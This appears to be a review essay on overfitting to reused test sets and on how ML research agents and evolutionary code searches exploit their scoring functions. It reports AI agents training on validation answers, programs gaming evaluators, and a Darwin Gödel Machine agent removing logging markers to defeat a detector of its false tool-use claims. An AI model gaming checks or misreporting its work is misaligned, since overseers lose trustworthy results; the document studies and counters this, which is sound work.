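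An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too close to zero in either, then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 with the largest training correlations. Accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to test the result, so the attributes had the same role as the random lists in the attack. Cross-validation, which splits the data into training and test sets in several ways, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still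 have chosen the attributes and tested the result on the same data.

### Limiting what the test set reveals

Using a fresh test set for every decision would avoid the problems of reuse, but few teams have the resources for this. Controlling how much each evaluation result reveals about the test examples, an approach from research on adaptive data analysis, requires fewer resources.

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each query, such as the accuracy of a model, the algorithm compares the training result with the holdout result. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training result, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random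 noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering queries. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot work out its exact value.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect people whose records are in a database. It limits how much any single example can affect an algorithm's answers, which also prevents an analyst from tailoring a model to the holdout examples. The number of queries Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting. An analyst whose models mostly generalise can therefore use the same set for a very long time.

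In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulation shows that the method can work in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover the simulation because it used smaller parameter values than the proof requires.

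Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve only about 100 times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the participant makes. Most submissions therefore leave the displayed score unchanged, which greatly reduces the number of models the feedback could have led the participant to.

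Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about a quarter, but it multiplies √(k/n), the scale of the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, by ten. The guarantee is achievable because it covers only the best model so far, not every submission. Other researchers had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

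A practical version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt strengthened their attack against it, but the leaderboard's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few places exchanged in the top ten and no statistically significant differences. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but it could not show much benefit because there was little overfitting to prevent.

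Later work found weaknesses in the method. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, since each account gets its own series of answers.

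### Why repeating the search is a poor check

A team that doubts its result might repeat the whole search on new data to see whether it gets a similar score. Biau (2026) proves in *The Random Analyst* that the two scores can agree closely even when both are wrong.

In his simplest model, an analyst has many independent ways to estimate the same quantity, each right on average, and reports the highest estimate. In one example, the true value is 0, each estimate uses 100 observations and the analyst tries 2,981 analyses. The estimate from a single analysis chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.100. The highest estimate averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033. Two teams that each run this search on their own data will therefore report nearly the same wrong number, and their results will typically be closer together than if each had chosen an analysis in advance. The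 chance that they pick the same analysis is only 1 in 2,981. Averaging their results reduces the random variation but not the bias.

Real candidates are rarely independent, so Biau replaces their number with a quantity called Gaussian width. This is the average size of the largest error among the candidates, measured in standard errors. If the errors of every pair of candidates have a correlation of 0.99, the width is a tenth of that for the same number of independent candidates. In another of his models, the analyst makes a series of yes-or-no choices. Twenty such choices give about a million possible analyses, but the bias is 3.6 standard errors, about what a few thousand independent analyses would produce. By the same reasoning, a thousand variants of one training recipe that make nearly the same mistakes will inflate the top score much less than a thousand unrelated models.

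Biau's theorems cover one large comparison, not searches in which each step responds to earlier results, as in the majority-vote attack. In his setting, the remedy is to test the chosen analysis on held-out data. Repeating the search on new data does not solve the problem, because the search would again use the same data both to choose the analysis and to report its result.

### How much overfitting there has been in practice

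The worst case requires someone to combine scores in a way that reveals information about individual examples. Researchers have done surprisingly little of this in ordinary research, even on test sets that thousands of people have used for years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused collections of labelled photographs. They closely followed the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores mainly to the new images being slightly harder, and not to reuse.

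Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, similarly finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably. That variation matters because noisy evaluation can look like overfitting, as the developers of AIRA2, an automated research system, found.

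This record has several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which means they are in effect already using the Ladder. Autoresearch keeps or reverts each edit in much the same way, although its agent sees the exact score and the program requires no minimum margin. Bertran and colleagues also cite work showing that submitted models tend to make similar predictions, which reduces the effective number of candidates much as correlation does in Biau's analysis.

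### Testing whether a short description is enough

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are simple to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final strategy might be just a familiar architecture, an optimiser and a few settings. If so, little information about the test examples can have reached the final model, and the error limit has to cover far fewer models than the full history of scores could have led to.

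AI agents make this testable, because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's experiments beyond what its instructions contain. Bertran and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus in three roles. An explorer repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and received its score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. A compressor read the explorer's records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). A reproducer then had to train a model using only this summary, the training data and some starter code, so it had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

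The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene-expression data, the sentiment of film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and the prediction of human preferences. For each one, Bertran and colleagues also kept a holdout set that no agent saw.

In these ordinary runs, the explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight datasets. The explorers set a new best validation score 41 times, and a reproducer given a 32-token summary matched the explorer at 38 of these checkpoints. The three failures were on the image-classification tasks, and doubling the summary to 64 tokens did not lead to fewer failures. Reproducers given a blank summary reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In a separate test on language modelling, performance held up with 16 tokens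 but dropped sharply with eight.

These results are not very precise. A reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its validation score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. For an explorer with 94% accuracy, that allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, so a reproducer could miss several small late improvements and still count as matching. The formal guarantee for a 32-token summary is also weak. With 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its error limit is about 20 points, because every possible string of tokens counts as a potential strategy. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose and use the number of tokens as a practical measure of complexity.

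In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each submitted model had beaten the previous best, not its score. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. The exact scores had apparently added little to the search.

One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed the budget in advance at 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so when the explorer reaches its j-th improvement, the other j − 1 must lie among the remaining 49 submissions. That allows one possible history at the first improvement and about 14 million at the seventh. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence across all the checkpoints, the error limit rises from 2.4 points at the first to 4.7 at the seventh. The limit for 50 models chosen in advance would be 2.8 points,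 so feedback loosens the guarantee, but only moderately.

A sharper calculation for classification tasks, and larger validation sets for some of them, reduced the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, and all fell within the limits. In some cases, the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which shows that the later model was better on data of that kind.

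### What happened when the agents could see the answers

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them direct access to the validation examples and labels. For several datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added incorrect labels, which rewards memorisation. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms.

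Reproducers received summaries of up to 128 tokens but could not see the validation data. They fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and did so at six of the other 64 (91% specificity). Reviewers could therefore treat a failure to reproduce as a warning sign of overfitting.

The perfect sensitivity is less impressive because the cheating explorers gained most of their advantage by training on data that the reproducers did not have, so the reproducers were almost bound to lose it. The experiment does not show that the method would catch a slower form of overfitting, in which an agent learns about the test set only through its scores. The ordinary runs could not test this either, because no clear overfitting occurred in them.

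Another possible weakness is that Claude may have learned from its training data which strategies work on these datasets, most of which are public and well known. That information would reach the agents without passing through the summary or the one-bit feedback. For most tasks, the validation and holdout sets were random halves of the same public evaluation data, so prior knowledge could raise scores on both and leave no gap between them. Bertran and colleagues argue that the explorers' gradual improvement and the failures with very short summaries count against this explanation, but they accept that data collected after the model's training would be a better test.

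None of these results can show that a metric measures the right thing, because systematic error recurs on fresh examples of the same kind. In the preference-prediction task, for example, a reward model that has learned to favour flattery could do just as well on the holdout set if the people whose choices it predicts also prefer flattery.

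## The gap between validation and test scores in automated machine-learning research

In the ordinary runs of Bertran and colleagues' compression experiments, agents never saw the validation examples and overfitted very little. Many research agents work under looser conditions, which give a bad candidate more ways to get the best validation score. These agents split the labelled data themselves, write the code that computes the score, and use that score both to guide the search and to choose what to submit.

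### How a research agent chooses what to submit

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe research agents as searching over programs. The agent starts with a task description and labelled training data. A language model writes a program that trains a model, scores it on validation examples and predicts the answers for a test set whose labels the agent cannot see. The agent runs the program and records its validation score. It then picks an earlier program and has the language model improve it, fix its errors or combine it with another. A greedy agent always picks the program with the highest validation score, while other search methods sometimes try weaker ones. When time runs out, the agent submits the program with the highest validation score.

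In this study, the validation score came from five-fold cross-validation. The program trained on four fifths of the labelled data, tested on the remaining fifth, repeated this until it had tested on every fifth, and averaged the five results.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a candidate's validation score and its test score. If this gap is the same for every candidate, it does not change which one is submitted. The selection gap matters for the submission because it is the difference in true performance between the best candidate and the one submitted. Researchers don't know the candidates' true performance, so they estimate the selection gap by comparing the submission with that of an oracle, an imaginary agent that sees the test scores and submits the candidate with the highest one.

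Suppose an agent writes three programs with validation accuracies of 92%, 91% and 90%, and test accuracies of 86%, 88% and 84%. It submits the first because that program has the highest validation accuracy, and the generalisation gap is six points. An oracle that chooses by test accuracy would submit the second, so the selection gap is two points.

The oracle picks the candidate with the highest test score, and the winner's curse inflates that score. Comparing an agent's pick with the oracle's therefore overstates the loss from imperfect selection. Even an agent that knew the true quality of every candidate could not close the whole gap between their test scores.

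### What better selection would be worth

Toledo and colleagues ran their agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, giving each agent 24 hours and one GPU per competition. MLE-bench compares an agent's test score with the competition's leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal at set percentiles. The medal rate is the share of runs that earn any medal.

Choosing the final submission with the oracle raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. This gain was at least as large as the one from the paper's main advance, a redesigned agent that raised the best medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%.

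In another experiment, test scores guided the whole search. This added 9.4 points for an agent that used Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising programs against little-explored ones, and 12.4 points for an evolutionary agent. Using test scores only to make the final choice recovered all of this gain, so the two agents had already written programs about as good as any that test scores would have led them to, but had submitted others. Two greedy agents, which build on whichever program ranks first, gained 15.0 and 16.6 points, and the final choice accounted for over 60% of the gain. A misleading score probably also harms the programs that greedy agents write next.

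Submitting several candidates helps where the rules allow it. Submitting three, chosen by validation score, improved performance by about 10%. This is of little use to a developer who has to release a single model, because picking the best of the three requires the test scores.

The gap between apparent and actual performance also grew with time. For AIDE, an earlier greedy agent, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In a 90-hour experiment, the tree-search agent began to get worse at about 50 hours, and the improved greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53% before it declined too. Validation scores kept rising throughout, and Toledo and colleagues concluded that the agents were overfitting.

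### AIRA2's hidden evaluation protocol

Several of the same researchers then redesigned the evaluation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a system built mainly at Meta in which eight language-model agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU. A central program keeps a population of candidates, favours the high-ranking ones as parents, and sends them to the agents to modify or combine. Its Hidden Consistent Evaluation protocol has four parts:

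1. Before the search starts, the system randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. Every candidate in every run gets the same split.
2. The agents see only the training labels.
3. The central program runs each finished candidate in a separate container and computes its score. The agents receive the score on the search set and never report one of their own.
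4. The search set guides the choice of parents. The final 10% has no influence until the search is over, when it decides which candidate to submit.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. Their main measure is percentile rank, the share of other leaderboard entries that a submission beats. To measure the protocol's effect, they also ran the system without it, letting the agents make their own validation splits and report their own scores. Both versions used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

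| Mean percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The ranks come from the paper's results table and have standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points. The protocol's benefit is slightly lower in the paper's text, which cites a graph, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. In both sets of figures, the benefit is large and only the version with the protocol kept improving after the first day.

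At 24 hours, the protocol raised the share of runs with any medal from 46.5% to 57.8%, but the share with a gold medal only from 30.7% to 32.2%. The best runs did about as well without the protocol, so much of the gain in percentile rank may come from avoiding poor submissions. The standard errors are about five percentage points, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Was the cause noise or memorisation?

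Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the apparent overfitting in earlier agents was mostly evaluation noise. They point to lucky splits, bugs that inflated scores, and errors in reading scores from program output. In some runs, a bug gave a candidate a perfect validation score regardless of the split, which ended all further progress.

The paper's main evidence against overfitting to the search set comes from comparing final choices made by search score with those made by score on the unused 10%. Test performance kept rising during the run when candidates were chosen by search score, and the two rules gave nearly the same results. With overfitting, choosing by search score should have given worse test results as the run went on, and choosing by the unused 10% should have done better. The oracle would have gained only about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

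This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not seriously overfit its hidden search set within 72 hours. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, because the protocol fixed the split, hid the labels and moved scoring outside the agent's control at the same time. Hidden labels are much harder to memorise, so the improvement does not rule out memorisation by agents that could see the labels. A version with a fixed split and external scoring but visible labels would help to separate the two explanations.

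The timing gives the noise explanation some support. The protocol's benefit was already 16.5 points after three hours, which suggests that the scores were unreliable from the start more than that overfitting built up slowly. But eight GPUs do a full day's single-GPU work in three hours, so there was some time for overfitting. The oracle results for the earlier tree-search and evolutionary agents also fit the noise explanation. If overfitting had misdirected those searches, the oracle should have had fewer good programs to choose from.

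The decline in the 90-hour runs is harder to explain. AIRA2 without the protocol mostly stalled between 24 and 72 hours, when its percentile rank fell by half a point, well within the margin of error, and its medal rate rose by one point. Whether noise can cause a decline depends on the kind of noise. A lucky split is a chance error. In a simple model with one round of selection and normally distributed errors of equal variance, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality, so this kind of luck explains a plateau more easily than a decline.

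A scoring bug is a systematic error and can cause a decline in the same way as the rare exploits in the earlier example. The falling medal rates in the longer runs are therefore better evidence of bugs or real overfitting than of lucky splits.

### Scoring every candidate in the same way

Agents that kept control of their own validation also provide evidence for the value of consistency. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared several ways for a coding agent to spend 24 hours on MLE-bench tasks. In their best-of-N method, the agent works in separate sessions of up to six hours, with no information from earlier sessions, and the system submits the result with the highest self-reported validation score. This submission fell 6.8 percentile points short of the oracle's choice, the largest gap of any search strategy they tried.

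When a single session ran for the full 24 hours, the gap was only 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the single session reused its validation code, which made its scores easier to compare. In separate sessions, the agent has to write new validation code each time, so a high score may reflect an easier validation check.

The gap also grew when several long sessions ran in parallel. On a set of 14 tasks, it was 2.8 points for one session, 4.0 for three independent sessions, and 9.7 for three sessions that could message each other. The oracle's choice from the messaging group had an average percentile of 68.6, close to the single session's 69.3. The group's actual submission scored 58.9, against 66.5 for the single session. The agents had still written good programs, but the system chose badly among them. With so few tasks, the confidence intervals are several points wide, so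 the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

A small selection gap is not always a good sign. An agent that produces only one candidate has a gap of zero, however bad the candidate is. However, the single long session had a higher medal rate than all the search strategies, so a lack of alternatives is unlikely to be the whole reason for its small gap.

Using the same validation examples for every candidate helps because much of the luck cancels out. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and the validation set has 1,000 examples. If each model gets its own random examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

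√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points

If they get the same examples, only those where one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If these make up 4% of cases, the standard error is

√(0.04 ÷ 1,000) = 0.6 percentage points

Cross-validation already provides some of this benefit because it tests each candidate on every labelled example once. It does not help if the candidates use different validation code.

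Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the selection gap when all candidates are scored on the same examples with the same code. Their small program, Orcetra, searches at random among standard models for tabular data. It scored every candidate on the test set and reported the highest score, while the two established tools it was compared with used the test set only once. With a time limit of 60 seconds, Orcetra appeared to beat both tools, winning on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

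To measure how choosing on the test set affected Orcetra's results, Zhang and Zhao ran new searches in which a validation set guided the choice. They also recorded every candidate's test score, so they could compare what Orcetra would have reported under either rule with the same candidates and training data. Across 104 datasets, Orcetra won 37.5% of the time when it chose on the test set and 32.7% when it chose on the validation set.

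On the 79 classification datasets, choosing the candidate with the best test score, instead of the best validation score, raised test accuracy by an average of 0.27 percentage points. The difference was zero on two-thirds of these datasets and reached 3.25 points on one. A formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent gave an average upper limit of 1.30 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute the smaller measured gain mainly to the candidates sharing test examples. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the formula's limit is relative to an average candidate, while the measured gain is relative to the candidate chosen on the validation set.

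Selecting models on the test set accounted for only a small part of Orcetra's false lead. On the retested datasets, its win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3% under a fair comparison, mostly because the original program had taken a median of 120 seconds per dataset, twice its limit. Some of the paper's graphs are still placeholders that describe the corrected run as in progress, so the figures may change.

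### Overfitting to six models

Consistent scoring does not prevent overfitting when the validation set is very small. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted a cheaper way to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to find a method that selects 32 of the tasks and uses them to estimate a model's score on the full set. They validated each method by fitting it to five models and measuring its error on the sixth, with each model held out in turn. The coding agent received the validation error and could then revise its method.

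Across 34 successive methods, validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The improvement in validation error did not carry over to that model. The rise is small and comes from only one withheld model, so it does not show that the last method was worse than the first.

The conditions made overfitting easy. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and the validation error depends on only six models. The agent also had all six models' results, so it could tailor its method to them. AIRA2's agents, by contrast, could not see the labels in the search set, and a tenth of a competition's training data usually contains far more than six examples.

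AIRA2's searches were also fairly short. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time can evaluate roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day on computationally heavy tasks. At that rate, eight agents would test at most about 480 candidates in three days, although they could test many more on lighter tasks. The AIRA2 team warns that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

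### Which design features account for the differences

| Study and method | Same examples for every candidate | Same scoring code | Validation answers visible to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | Yes, through cross-validation, but divided differently | Not guaranteed | Yes | Oracle gains 9 to 13 points of medal rate |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, full protocol | Yes | Yes | No | Oracle gains about 4 percentile points |
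| Brilliantov and colleagues, best-of-N | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Oracle gains 6.8 percentile points |
| Brilliantov and colleagues, single session | Probably | Probably | Yes | Oracle gains 1.9 percentile points |
| Zhang and Zhao, corrected search | Yes | Yes | No, a fixed program ran the search | Oracle gains 0.27 points of accuracy |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Yes, but only six models | Yes | Yes | Validation error almost vanishes, with no gain on a new model |

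The studies use different tasks, models and units, so their gaps are only roughly comparable. The comparison within Brilliantov and colleagues' study is more reliable because it kept the agent and time limit the same. It suggests that consistent scoring can keep the selection gap small even when the agent can see the validation answers. Hiding the answers and scoring externally also protect against bugs and against an agent that fits the answers directly.

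There is less evidence for keeping a separate set to choose the final model. In AIRA2, doing so made little difference, at least for searches of up to 72 hours, and it used a tenth of the labelled data. The search set used another tenth, and AIRA2 did not retrain the chosen model on either set before submitting it.

Orcetra's results suggest that withholding data from training may significantly reduce a model's performance. When Zhang and Zhao took the model chosen on the validation set and retrained it on all the training data, its win rate rose from 32.7% to 40.4%, a bigger gain than Orcetra had got from choosing on the test set. A team can therefore hold out data during the search and train on it afterwards, but it then submits a model it has not tested on held-out data.

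## How evolutionary search exploits its scoring function

AIRA2 and many similar systems create new programs by changing old ones that scored well. Scoring errors therefore do more harm than in best-of-n, where a candidate with an inflated score causes only one bad choice. In an evolutionary search, that candidate also becomes a parent, and its descendants can inherit whatever inflated its score.

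### One generation of a search

A language model stores data about every token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which takes up a lot of memory when the prompt is long. An eviction policy decides which entries to throw away. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for a better policy with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that resembles Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Their fitness function was accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks, after the policy had discarded a set share of the cache. One generation went as follows:

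1. **Choose parents.** OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations, called islands, and draws a parent from one of them. The draw favours programs that are recent and have high scores.
2. **Mutate.** A language model receives the parent's code along with three to five other programs, which have high scores or differ from the rest. It then writes an edit to the parent.
3. **Score.** OpenEvolve drops programs that fail to load and tests the rest on a small sample of the benchmark. Those that score at least 45 go on to a larger sample.
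4. **Keep.** Each island sorts its programs into a grid by length and by how unusual their code is, with one program per cell. A newcomer takes an occupied cell only if it has a higher score. From time to time, some programs also migrate to a neighbouring island.

In the longest run, about 12% of the edits survived all of these steps. The grid preserves variety, because a mediocre program can survive if no other program resembles it. Other systems preserve variety when they choose parents. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems. GEPA draws parents from programs that do especially well on particular test cases, and ShinkaEvolve gives extra weight to novel programs and to those with few children. None of these methods excludes an exploit that raises a program's score on every test case.

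### How one exploit takes over

An exploit can spread quickly under realistic search settings. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses population settings from OpenEvolve. Each island holds at most five programs, and the search draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and 30% from the rest. The top fifth of five programs is a single program, so an exploit with an unbeatable score immediately becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates.

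Suppose that nine in ten children of a program with an exploit still contain it, that parents without the exploit never produce it, and that the island always keeps its five highest scorers. The first program with the exploit has a 0.7 chance of being chosen as the next parent, so the next candidate has a 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, chance of containing the exploit. This chance rises to 83% as copies fill the other places. After the exploit first appears, it takes an average of five or six more candidates for all five programs to contain it. Migration can then carry it to another island, where it will again rank first.

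The exploit can also spread to programs that do not descend from the one where it first appeared. OpenEvolve gives the language model other high-scoring programs as examples, so the model may copy an exploit from one of them when modifying a parent program that has none.

### Exploits from before language models

Researchers shared stories of such failures long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of them. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and selected them for speed over land. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because they moved fast while falling.

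GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying digital organisms, wanted to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and the population evolved to stop copying there but kept copying outside it.

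### Recent cases and their causes

AlphaEvolve searches in much the same way as OpenEvolve. The user provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed how its length is computed, which Python allows. If the evaluation function counts items with the standard length command, it gets whatever number the new rule returns. This can happen with the evaluation code intact, because that code relies on a list supplied by the candidate.

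Users sometimes choose a score that matches their goal less closely because it guides the search better. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. An all-or-nothing score could not show whether the search was getting closer, so the mathematician asked about partial credit, while warning that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges. A score like this is easier to optimise, but a high value no longer guarantees a valid solution, so the user needs to check separately that every edge is cut.

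Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure but do not count them. Their evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage records, so it shows how exploits arise but not how often.

The cache-policy searches provide clearer evidence, because Poudel and colleagues traced two failures to particular lines of code. In a set of four runs, two scored 95.6, exactly what the model achieves with its whole cache. A policy that discards most of the cache should score lower. Poudel and colleagues checked the winning programs and found that they kept every token.

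The programs used a standard function that reorders the tokens so that the k best come last. A mutation had deleted the next step, which should have kept only those k. The evaluator measured accuracy but not how many tokens remained, so a policy that discarded nothing received an excellent score.

Poudel and colleagues then restored the missing step and retested both programs with 88% of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 69.2 for an existing method called ChunkKV. The exploit had hidden this difference because a program that keeps every token gets the same score however it ranks them, so the search could not favour good ranking rules over bad ones.

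The other failure occurred in a run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program was genuine and scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 scored by FRC, the team's best policy. By iteration 1,264, a different line of programs had lost the same step and scored 95.6. The search did not retain the genuine program.

This time the deleted code was outside the part of the file that the team had marked as editable. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers. Its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them, although a comment in the file did.

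An earlier search failed without exploiting its scoring function. Its score was accurate, but only for an easy version of the task, in which policies discarded just 12% of the cache. The best policy scored 85.5. When Poudel and colleagues tested it on harder settings, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods with 25% of the cache discarded and 40 points behind with 83% discarded.

Even FRC's advantage is narrower than its RULER scores suggest. On RULER, it beat every other compression method tested in all 12 settings that discarded at least 75% of the cache. On LongBench-v2, which tests understanding of long documents, it scored 0.187 with 83% of the cache discarded, while ExpectedAttention, another compression method, scored 0.264.

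*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over coding agents that rewrite their own code. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when they had not, so the researchers ran a search that scored agents on avoiding such false claims. The scoring function detected these claims using special markers in the agents' tool-use logs. One agent was instructed not to remove the code that wrote the markers, but it did so anyway and got a perfect score, because this disabled the detector without addressing the false claims.

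### Countermeasures

In the AlphaEvolve, cache-policy and Darwin Gödel Machine exploits, the evaluator relied on something the candidate controlled, such as the length of a list, the number of tokens kept or the contents of a log. The most direct fix is for the evaluator to check these things itself. Poudel and colleagues now require a policy to return the right number of tokens, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. They treat a policy that breaks these rules as invalid, however accurate it is.

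ShinkaEvolve applies the same idea more generally by allowing only programs that pass a correctness test to become parents. OpenEvolve has no such requirement. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two on ten problems in computer systems, each produced the best result about equally often. The comparison did not test resistance to exploits, and each run lasted only 100 iterations, so it is weak evidence about longer searches.

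These checks catch only failures someone has thought of. AlphaEvolve's developers have a language model examine each experiment before it starts and point out known loopholes. Users can also run their code and evaluation function on a small scale first. Bäuerle and colleagues found the warnings useful, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the searches. Users typically started with short runs, looked at what the winning programs had constructed, closed any loophole they found and started again.

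Poudel and colleagues propose that OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the marked region, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code, and that its instructions tell the language model about the restriction. They have not measured how these changes would affect exploits. Enforcing the restriction would have blocked the cache-policy failure in the 1,500-iteration run, and probably the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its markers. It would not have stopped the candidate that redefined the list, because that candidate did not edit the evaluation function.

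A smaller editable region does not have to weaken the search. Poudel and colleagues' early runs had a wide region and began from a poor scoring formula. None of the 2,000 iterations in their four-run sweep used any of the three features that make up FRC. The team then narrowed the region to the scoring formula and required the program's input to include those features. The next run reached 90.1 on the full benchmark in 500 iterations, while the best earlier run reached about 73. This was a single run, and the required features may account for most of the gain.

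Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a search system that can flag exploits nobody has listed in advance. After a candidate gets its score, a separate language-model agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Candidates it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Ishibashi and colleagues give 2.634 as the best human result. They ran each version of the system twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates in one version and 16.6% in another, which also let the agents consult a database of past attempts. The inspector flagged none when the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote the programs.

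Without the inspector, the stronger model's searches recorded scores above ten billion. The true value cannot reach 2.9, because the circles' total area cannot exceed the square's. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded all scores above 3 from the searches without the inspector before reporting the best result.

| Model and version | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without | Candidates with inspection | Candidates without |
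|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
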